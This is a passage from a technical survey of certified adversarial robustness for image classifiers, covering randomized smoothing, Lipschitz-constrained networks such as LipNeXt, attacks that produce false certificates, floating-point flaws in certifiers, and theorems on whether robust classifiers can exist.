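Neither proof assumes anything about f. If pA and pB are all the defender knows, no larger radius can be guaranteed, because any longer change would alter the vote for some base classifier with the same vote shares. A particular classifier may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose f has a single input and returns "dog" within 0.52σ of zero and "cat" everywhere else. At zero, 60% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", so the certified radius is only 0.25σ. But moving away from zero in either direction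 raises that share, so no change to the input can alter the vote.

### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
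4. If the limit is above one half, return the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step sets pB to 1 − pA, its largest possible value.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63 instead of 0.64. If 900 of 1,000 agree, it is about 0.55. If all 100,000 agree, the limit for pA is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 1.9. With 100,000 copies, the radius can't be larger than this, even for a base classifier that gives every image the same label and so never changes its prediction. Certifying a radius of 2.0 would take about 220,000 copies in full agreement, and a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million.

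The certificate is probabilistic because an unlucky draw of noise can make the certified radius too large. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without this uncertainty, says that even an error rate below 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more samples. For moderate radii, however, the error rate can be lowered with little loss. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples, reducing the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the permitted error rate.

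Computation time is a bigger obstacle. On one graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and an ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months at that speed, so the team certified a sample of 500.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and reached 65% accuracy, but it abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can also cause abstentions without exceeding the certified radius, by making the vote nearly even. The theorem guarantees which label would win with unlimited samples, but a small sample may not show a clear winner.

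Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that certification requires. *RRISE* (2026) uses a surrogate estimator to infer radii faster when many images share the same base classifier and noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that take less computation but have a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs instead of for each one. In any such scheme, an estimated radius proves robustness for a particular image only if the estimate has a proven error bound.

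### Training the base classifier

Ordinary networks do poorly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, but it could not certify any radius above about 0.95. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but certified accuracy was 19% at a radius of 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

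*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combines smoothing with adversarial training, using an attack adapted to the smoothed classifier. The certificates remain valid even if the attack is imperfect, because training only changes the base classifier and the theorem holds for any base classifier.

A later approach leaves the classifier unchanged and removes the noise first. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, which learns to remove Gaussian noise. At stage t of its noising process, an image x becomes

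√αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · noise

where αₜ falls as t increases. The team chose the stage at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ equals σ², multiplied the noisy copy by √αₜ, and had the model estimate the clean image. An off-the-shelf classifier then labelled the estimate.

They used one denoising step per copy, although image generators normally take hundreds or thousands. A single step takes far less computation and gave higher accuracy. The team suspects that repeated steps lose information about the original image, since each adds new noise.

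The denoiser here is part of the base classifier, unlike in the diffusion defences that attackers broke. If the denoiser works badly, fewer noisy copies get the right label and the radius shrinks, but the proof remains valid.

The table gives certified accuracies at several L2 radii, collected by Carlini and colleagues. Each figure is the method's best result at that radius, so figures in the same row may come from classifiers with different noise levels.

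| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 16% | not reported | not reported | 22% | 2% | not reported |
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 19% | 12% | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| Adversarially trained base classifier | 56% | 27% | 20% | 67.4% | 57.6% | 38.3% |
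| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | not reported | not reported | not reported | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Adversarial training helped at every radius in the table. The diffusion denoiser helped most at small radii and did worse than adversarial training on ImageNet at a radius of 3.0. With the denoiser, the classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 82.8% clean accuracy, compared with 65% for the adversarially trained one.

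Part of the diffusion method's advantage comes from scale and extra data. Its ImageNet version combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier, while Cohen and colleagues used the much smaller ResNet-50. The ImageNet figure of 71.1% comes from only 1,000 images, so its margin of error is almost 3 percentage points.

Large models make certification slower. The CIFAR-10 version processes 825 noisy copies per second on a data-centre graphics processor. Certifying one image with 100,000 copies therefore takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images would take two weeks on one processor.

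*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes a remaining weakness of smoothing with diffusion models to errors in estimating the noise, which cause the classifier to receive images unlike those it was trained on. It reports that correcting for this mismatch gave the highest certified accuracy so far for this type of smoothing.

### Adapting the noise to the image

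Using a single noise level for all images is wasteful, because some remain recognisable under much more noise than others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) therefore varies the noise level, σ, from image to image. But Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes the same σ for the original image and every altered copy. An attacker may be able to change σ by altering the image, so the defender also has to prove that σ stays constant within the certified radius.

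Another way to adapt at test time is to take several noisy looks at an image and let the earlier ones guide the later ones. Each look gives an attacker's change another chance to affect the result, so the proof has to count them all. With Gaussian noise, two looks with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ allow the same guarantee as a single look with σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

A defender with a total noise level of σ = 0.5 could use one noisy copy of the image, at σ₁ = 1, to locate the object, then mask the background and classify the rest from a second noisy copy at σ₂ = 0.58. Adaptation helps if masking the background improves accuracy more than the extra noise in the second copy (0.58 instead of 0.5) reduces it.

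### Why smoothing is weak against L-infinity changes

An L2 certificate of radius R also covers L-infinity changes up to R/√d, where d is the number of colour values. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned diffusion classifier's certified accuracy of 65.5% at an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore means at least 65.5% for L-infinity changes up to 2.3/255. The best certified network in the 2026 verification competition reached 66.04% at 2/255, so smoothing is competitive at this radius, though its guarantee is probabilistic and it used extra training data.

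Covering an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of CIFAR-10 images even at the smaller radius of 1.5, while networks trained for L-infinity proofs certify over 35% at 8/255. On ImageNet, the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of about 6, twice the largest in the table.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that a different kind of noise would work for other norms. But three papers from 2020 showed that changing the noise can't remove the dependence on d for L-infinity.

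In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise drawn independently for each colour value from the same symmetric distribution. They considered a base classifier that uses only the sum of all the values. Independent noise mostly cancels in this sum, which varies by only about σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by t raises the sum by td, so a t of around σ/√d can be enough to change the vote.

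Under their bound, for σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, no noise of this kind can guarantee an L-infinity radius above 5.1/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.73/255 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise achieves 2.9/255 and 0.42/255, which leaves little room for improvement. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation is far worse and can guarantee at most 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10, whatever the vote shares.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution, including noise whose values depend on one another. A guarantee for all base classifiers requires the shifted noise to be hard to distinguish from the original noise. For a fixed L-infinity radius and a fixed lead in the vote, the noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the colour values. Since colour values have a limited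 range, the noise hides the picture when d is large enough. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by √d gives nearly the best L-infinity radius that smoothing can guarantee.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that a need for large noise is only indirect evidence of low accuracy. They prove a direct limit on certified accuracy, which holds even if the noise distribution varies with the image. When d is large, smoothing cannot achieve useful certified accuracy beyond an L-infinity radius of the order of 1/√d if the robustness proof uses only the label probabilities.

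These are general limits, and natural images can be easier because neighbouring pixels often carry the same information. Cohen and colleagues observed that larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Enlarging an image fourfold in height and width turns each original pixel into 16 copies, and averaging them allows σ to be four times as large. The L2 radius then grows fourfold, as does √d, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. The L-infinity radius shrinks when the extra pixels carry new details that the classifier needs.

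*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) acknowledges that the dimension results make smoothing look "doomed" for high-dimensional problems, and analyses the certification process for ways around them. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an L2 radius for the full image. The theorem of Yang and colleagues does not rule out proofs that use more than label probabilities, but these need extra information about the base classifier, which makes them less general than standard smoothing.

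### Confident certificates for wrong labels

*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which obtains large certificates for wrong labels. It makes smooth, natural-looking changes that are larger than the certified size and move the image deep into the region of a wrong class.

Vo and colleagues found that much smaller changes can be enough. Their attack, GhostCert, adds noise to a batch of copies of an image and uses PGD to find one change that makes the network mislabel as many of the copies as possible. It alters only the regions that matter most to the network's decision and follows the outlines of objects so that the result looks natural.

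In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert changed it by an L2 distance of 4, and the classifier then gave it a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. The Shadow Attack needed a change of 13.28 for a radius of 1.14. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per certificate, and 1.23 is the largest radius that this many can support at σ = 0.5, so apparently every copy got the same wrong label.

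This is consistent with the theorem. The two photographs have different labels, so their certified regions cannot overlap, and the distance between them must be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63. The actual distance was 4. On ImageNet, an L2 change of 4 spread evenly over all the colour values is about 2.6/255 per value, so a change can be far outside the certified radius and still be hard to see.

Vo and colleagues tested the GhostCert attack with changes of L2 length 2 to 10 on 100 correctly certified ImageNet photographs for each classifier and noise level. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it succeeded on nearly all photographs against a smoothed group of three networks at σ = 0.25. Against DensePure, a defence with a diffusion denoiser, it succeeded on 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change. However, the paper's formal definition of success covers every image that loses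 its original certificate, so these rates may include abstentions as well as false certificates.

The targeted results are clearer, because they count only certificates for a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. GhostCert reached over 80% against the group of three networks at σ = 0.25, but did worse with more noise. When the permitted change was too small, the attack often made the classifier abstain instead. Against a single network at σ = 0.5, this happened for 84% of photographs at an L2 limit of 2.

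The evidence that people would not notice the changes is weaker. In a user study, participants chose GhostCert images as more natural than Shadow Attack images 58% to 74% of the time. That comparison doesn't establish that people would mistake GhostCert images for unaltered photographs.

A large radius is also not evidence that an image is free of tampering. *Position* (2025) argues this and adds that certificates can even guide an attacker. No change smaller than the radius can alter the label, so the attacker can skip those changes.

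## Guarantees from networks with bounded sensitivity

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote can change. Designers can instead build such a limit into the network's layers. The certificate then needs only the scores from one ordinary run of the network, and it holds with certainty.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the list of scores moves by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. This movement does the most damage when it lowers the predicted class's score and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. Each score then changes by L‖δ‖/√2, and the margin falls by √2 · L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

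margin / (L√2)

With L = 1, a margin of 0.34 gives a radius of 0.24. The common L2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14) requires a margin of 0.2. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states a version of this theorem for other norms.

### Why ordinary networks gain nothing

Networks built from standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. The simplest upper bound on it is the product of the layers' constants. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, its constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1. If a network has 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

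The product of the layers' constants is often far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4.

Ordinary training leaves the decision boundary close to the images, so a better estimate would not be enough. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard convolutional network, around a CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certified radius for that image could exceed that distance. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

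### Three ways to enforce the bound

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Most designers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, as a rotation does. A matrix that only avoids stretching vectors may shrink them in some directions, and over many layers this shrinkage can leave almost no margin.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss based on the squared difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which is zero when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, each step on this penalty changes a stretch factor s into s(1 + ½(1 − s²)). A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But there is time for only a few such steps between training updates, and the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, so the matrices end up only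 nearly orthogonal. If 50 layers each had a Lipschitz constant of 1.01, the network's constant could be as high as 1.64.

Most methods instead compute W from unrestricted parameters θ with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has one free number a, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Training can therefore set a to any value without breaking the bound. Each training step must also compute the formula and its gradient, although designers can usually store the resulting matrix once training ends. Convolutions are harder to constrain this way. Some methods apply the formula after a Fourier transform, which adds a forward and an inverse transform to each layer even when the trained network is in use.

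The remaining approach changes the optimiser. It starts with an orthogonal W, removes the part of the gradient that would make W non-orthogonal, and then moves along the curved surface, or manifold, of orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, it changes the rotation angle slightly instead of changing the matrix's four entries separately. Brau and colleagues know of no method that does this directly for convolution kernels.

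The rest of the network must also satisfy the bound. A skip connection adds a block's input x to its output f(x), which can double the constant, so a weighted average of x and f(x) is safer because it keeps the constant at or below 1. ReLUs satisfy the bound but discard negative values, so many designers use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs and preserves the vector's length.

### Losses that enlarge margins

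An ordinary network can enlarge its margins by multiplying all its scores by ten, but this also multiplies L by ten and leaves the certified radius unchanged. If L is fixed, the network must move its decision boundary away from the training images to enlarge its margins, and several losses encourage this.

The hinge loss is max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin), with the margin measured from the true class. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a margin of 0.15 gives a loss of about 0.05, and any margin above 0.2 gives zero loss. A smoother version subtracts √2 · L · ε from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy, so the true class must still have the highest score after the subtraction. It also divides the scores by a temperature. Higher temperatures increase certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

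GloRo, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. The predicted class scores higher than this extra class exactly when the prediction is certified at ε, so training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the scores, including the extra one, rewards predictions that are both correct and certified. EMMA, a later loss, adjusts the added amount to whichever wrong class is currently closest to the correct one. The loss for BRONet, a 2025 network, gives less weight to images whose margins are already large.

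### Why standard attention layers do not fit

Transformers divide their input into tokens, and an attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of tokens, so one part of the input can control how strongly the output responds to another.

An attention layer whose learned weights all equal 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant. The layer replaces each token with an average of all the tokens, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its product with the token being replaced. If the tokens are the numbers 0, c and −c, and the first changes from 0 to a small t, its output changes by about t(2c² + 1)/3. The change is magnified about 67 times for c = 10 and 6,667 times for c = 100, and the magnification grows without limit as c increases.

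Restricting the inputs makes a bound possible. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that the core attention step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if all its input vectors have length 1. For longer vectors, the bound grows with the product of their lengths. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) redesigns the layer to have a constant of 1, but this holds only for step sizes that depend on the range of the inputs. Other designs replace the dot products in attention with squared distances or a scaled cosine similarity. With squared distances, the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

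### LipNeXt and its predecessors

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) describes a network without attention or ordinary convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the picture, possibly changing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, divided equally among the four directions, and combines channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

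The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by computing each update with a matrix exponential. Because each update is small, a few terms of a series usually approximate the exponential well. The approximation errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This takes less computation than earlier methods and made networks of up to two billion parameters practical.

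The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three L2 radii. "Generated images" means the designers added images from a diffusion model to the training set.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 21 million parameters | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL, 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet, 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
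| BRONet, 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Cayley, 68 million | yes | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

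The type of orthogonal layer seems to matter less than the other choices. With generated images and a modern design, Cayley layers from 2021 came within a percentage point of BRONet on every measure. LipNeXt's lead over BRONet is small at 256 million parameters, and most of its gain in clean accuracy comes from doubling that number. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt certified fewer images than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which the paper attributes to robust overfitting. AOL did best at 108/255 but had the lowest clean accuracy.

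On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy against L2 changes of up to 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% when also trained on generated images, which LipNeXt did not use here. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is therefore only half a point above the best earlier result. The guarantee also covers only small changes. An L2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over all the colour values of a 224 × 224 pixel image alters each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

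A separate LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. This is a much clearer improvement. However, randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reaches 29.5% certified accuracy even at a radius of 2, although its guarantee is only probabilistic. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues names no newer image classifier than LipNeXt.

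Larger networks may still improve these figures. In experiments with 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference.

### Underestimated constants

The theorem behind a certificate assumes that L is correct and that all arithmetic is exact, and a real program can violate both assumptions. Since the radius is the margin divided by L√2, underestimating L makes the radius too large.

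Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, underestimates it. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, and measures how much W stretches the result. W can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. Suppose W leaves the first entry of a two-entry vector unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.9. Its norm is 1, but it stretches a vector with two equal entries by a factor of only 0.951. A program that used 0.951 as the norm of each of 20 such layers would estimate L as 0.37 instead of 1 and report radii 2.7 times too large.

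Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller. Each iteration replaces the current matrix W with WᵀW, which squares every stretch factor and makes the largest one more dominant. Taking the matching root at the end gives a bound for the original matrix. In the example, the bound starts at 1.35 and falls to 1.13, 1.05, 1.01 and 1.001. The upper bound is valid even if the program stops early.

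### Flaws in a published certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues had released for GloRo. The most damaging was in its power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. When the weights were tiny, the vector's length was much smaller than 10⁻⁹, so the estimate of L came out far too small.

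To exploit this flaw, the team trained an MNIST network with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. The team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

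Another mistake was that, when comparing the top class with its rivals, the code left out every class tied with the top one instead of only the top class itself. The program therefore certified an input with equal scores for all classes at any radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. The third flaw came from rounding, which could turn the constants of a network with extremely small weights into zero. The program would then certify every input.

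Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. The replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On an honestly trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original program. The flaws therefore matter mainly when someone else supplies the network or the input. But exact fractions are slow, and computing the constants for a small CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

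### Rounding in the network itself

The verified program still treated the network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers. Near one million, adjacent floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a network adds a million to 0.031 and then subtracts it, the result is 0, but for 0.032 the result is 0.0625. Two inputs on either side of such a rounding point can be as close together as the format allows and still produce outputs 0.0625 apart, so no reasonable Lipschitz constant holds for the rounded computation.

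In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used this effect to produce false certificates from the verified program. For normally trained networks, a search found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted it again in the last layer. In exact arithmetic the addition and subtraction cancel almost completely, so the certificates hardly changed, and each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A search then disproved at least 24 certificates for MNIST images, 204 for the clothing images of Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

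Murray's repair bounds the rounding error at the original image and at every image within the radius, then subtracts that bound from the margin before issuing a certificate. The corrected program rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. The share of certified predictions fell from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST and from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a more precise 64-bit run tightened the bound and raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. A proof assistant checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

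Other kinds of certifier have the same weakness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard got complete verifiers to issue false certificates by searching for images almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes adversarial examples that, because of rounding, lie inside the certified radii of unaltered test images, and suggests interval arithmetic as a remedy.

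According to Murray, most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic. ERAN, an older verifier, does account for rounding. When Murray applied it to the CIFAR-10 network with 32-bit arithmetic, the network's certified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though the test left out part of the rounding error.

Individual layers can also break the bound. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library of layers with a constant of 1, reports that the original code for one published activation function lacked a factor of 1/√2. The function's constant was therefore √2, so ten such layers could make a certified radius up to 32 times too large. The team found the mistake by measuring how much the layers stretch sampled inputs.

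Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Each of its 32 blocks multiplies by an orthogonal matrix three times. If rounding raised the constant of each multiplication to 1.001, the network's constant could reach 1.10, and the certified radii would be up to 10% too large. Computing upper bounds for the trained matrices would rule this out. Rounding while the network runs would need a separate correction, which left no certificates in Murray's tests with another 16-bit format.

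## Theorems about when robustness is possible

Unlike certificates, the theorems in this section cover every classifier, or every learning algorithm, for a whole kind of data. People often cite them to explain why defences fail, but they mix up three claims:

- No robust classifier exists for the task.
- A robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn one.
- Nobody has yet certified a robust classifier for the task.

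The last claim describes present methods and implies neither of the others. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy in the comparisons above is 40.39%, which doesn't establish how robust a classifier could be. A robust network may also lack a certificate because verifying a given network is NP-complete. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives four possible explanations for the lack of robust classifiers. Either none exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

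### Concentration of measure

The best-known arguments that no robust classifier exists rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space. If every input is a list of 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, a typical input has an L2 length of √3072, or about 55. Any classifier that is wrong on 1% of these inputs has an error region, which is the set of inputs it gets wrong.

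The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, among all regions with a given probability, a half-space has the least probability within any given distance of it. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and one with a probability of 1% begins 2.33 from the centre. The inputs within a distance r of this half-space, including those inside it, have probability Φ(r − 2.33), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. This probability is 50% for r = 2.33 and 99% for r = 4.65, and it is at least as high for any other error region with a probability of 1%.

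So 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an input that the classifier gets wrong, a distance about one-twelfth the length of a typical input. A random step of length 4.65 would move an input only about 0.08 towards the flat boundary, so random noise of that size would rarely cause an error. Making the classifier more accurate helps little. If it were wrong on one input in a million, 99% of inputs would still lie within 7.1 of an error.

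In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied a similar case in which a network has to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger one with the same centre. Their trained networks made very few errors on random points but had adversarial examples close to most points. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn object that this task has an easy robust solution: measuring the length of the input. A classifier that does this makes no errors, so no point on either sphere is close to a misclassified one.

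*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), by Mahloujifar and colleagues, extends the argument to every "concentrated" distribution, meaning one in which any region with a fixed share of the probability is close to almost all the rest. For example, if an input is a list of n independent values and distance is the number of values that differ, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n values to cause an error. For n = 3,072 and an error rate of 1%, a standard inequality for independent variables implies that changing at most 168 values is enough for 99% of inputs.

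These results count only inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, instead counts any small change that alters the prediction, so it doesn't need to assume an initial error rate. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the main condition of the 2018 result is that the classifier assigns the class in question to less than half of the cube of possible images. This condition is mild when there are more than two classes.

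In any dimension, at most 0.6% of the cube's volume is then more than an L2 distance of 1 from the other half. That distance is small compared with the diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-10 images, which is 55. Let U be the highest density of the class's images, relative to images spread evenly over the cube. At most 0.6% × U of the class can then be both correctly labelled and safe from changes of length 1. If U is 10, at least 94% of the class is either mislabelled or vulnerable.

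### Whether images are spread out enough

The theorem guarantees less as U grows. If images of cats filled a region only half as wide as the cube in each of the 3,072 directions, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal. Real photographs probably occupy a far smaller region, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like noise.

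The Gaussian argument has the same problem, because pixels are not independent. If each colour value varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the distance of 4.65 would become an L2 change of 1.16, which is small enough to worry about. But if all the values rose and fell together by the same amount, the L2 change would be 64, more than the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so real images fall somewhere in between.

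In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) assume that a generator turns a list of independent normal numbers into an image. A modest change to that list is enough to produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, the image changes by at most L times as much as the list. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn reply that people seem to classify images robustly while making some errors, which suggests that for real images L is too large for the theorem to be informative.

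*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tests the concentration assumption on image collections. It searches for a region that contains a set share of the images but has few others nearby. If such a region exists, a classifier could in principle make all its errors there and be robust elsewhere. The paper concludes that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems are no reason to stop looking for better classifiers.

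*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), by Pal and colleagues, argues that a different kind of concentration helps the defender, in which most of the probability lies in a tiny part of the space. The paper proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this sense. Suppose all inputs lie in a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the L2 budget is 0.01. An image with a robust label must lie at least 0.01 inside the region with that label. Removing a layer 0.01 thick from any region within the ball leaves at most 0.99³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nearly all of a robustly classified class must fit into what remains.

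Conversely, Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that stay almost separate when enlarged by the budget. This is consistent with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which rules out robustness only for classes spread widely through the cube.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart image classes are. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in the L-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The gaps in the other datasets they examined were also well above twice the usual budget. A classifier that compares an image's distances to the nearest example of each class would therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on the training images.

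This shows that the training images don't rule out robustness, but it doesn't produce a useful classifier. A new cat photograph may be far from every cat in the training set, and classifiers based on pixel distances get most CIFAR-10 test images wrong. The gap between photographs also doesn't show that every altered image keeps its meaning, and some did not in the labelling test by Bartoldson and colleagues. Even so, for most images at the usual budgets, there is little reason to think a robust classifier cannot exist.

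### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

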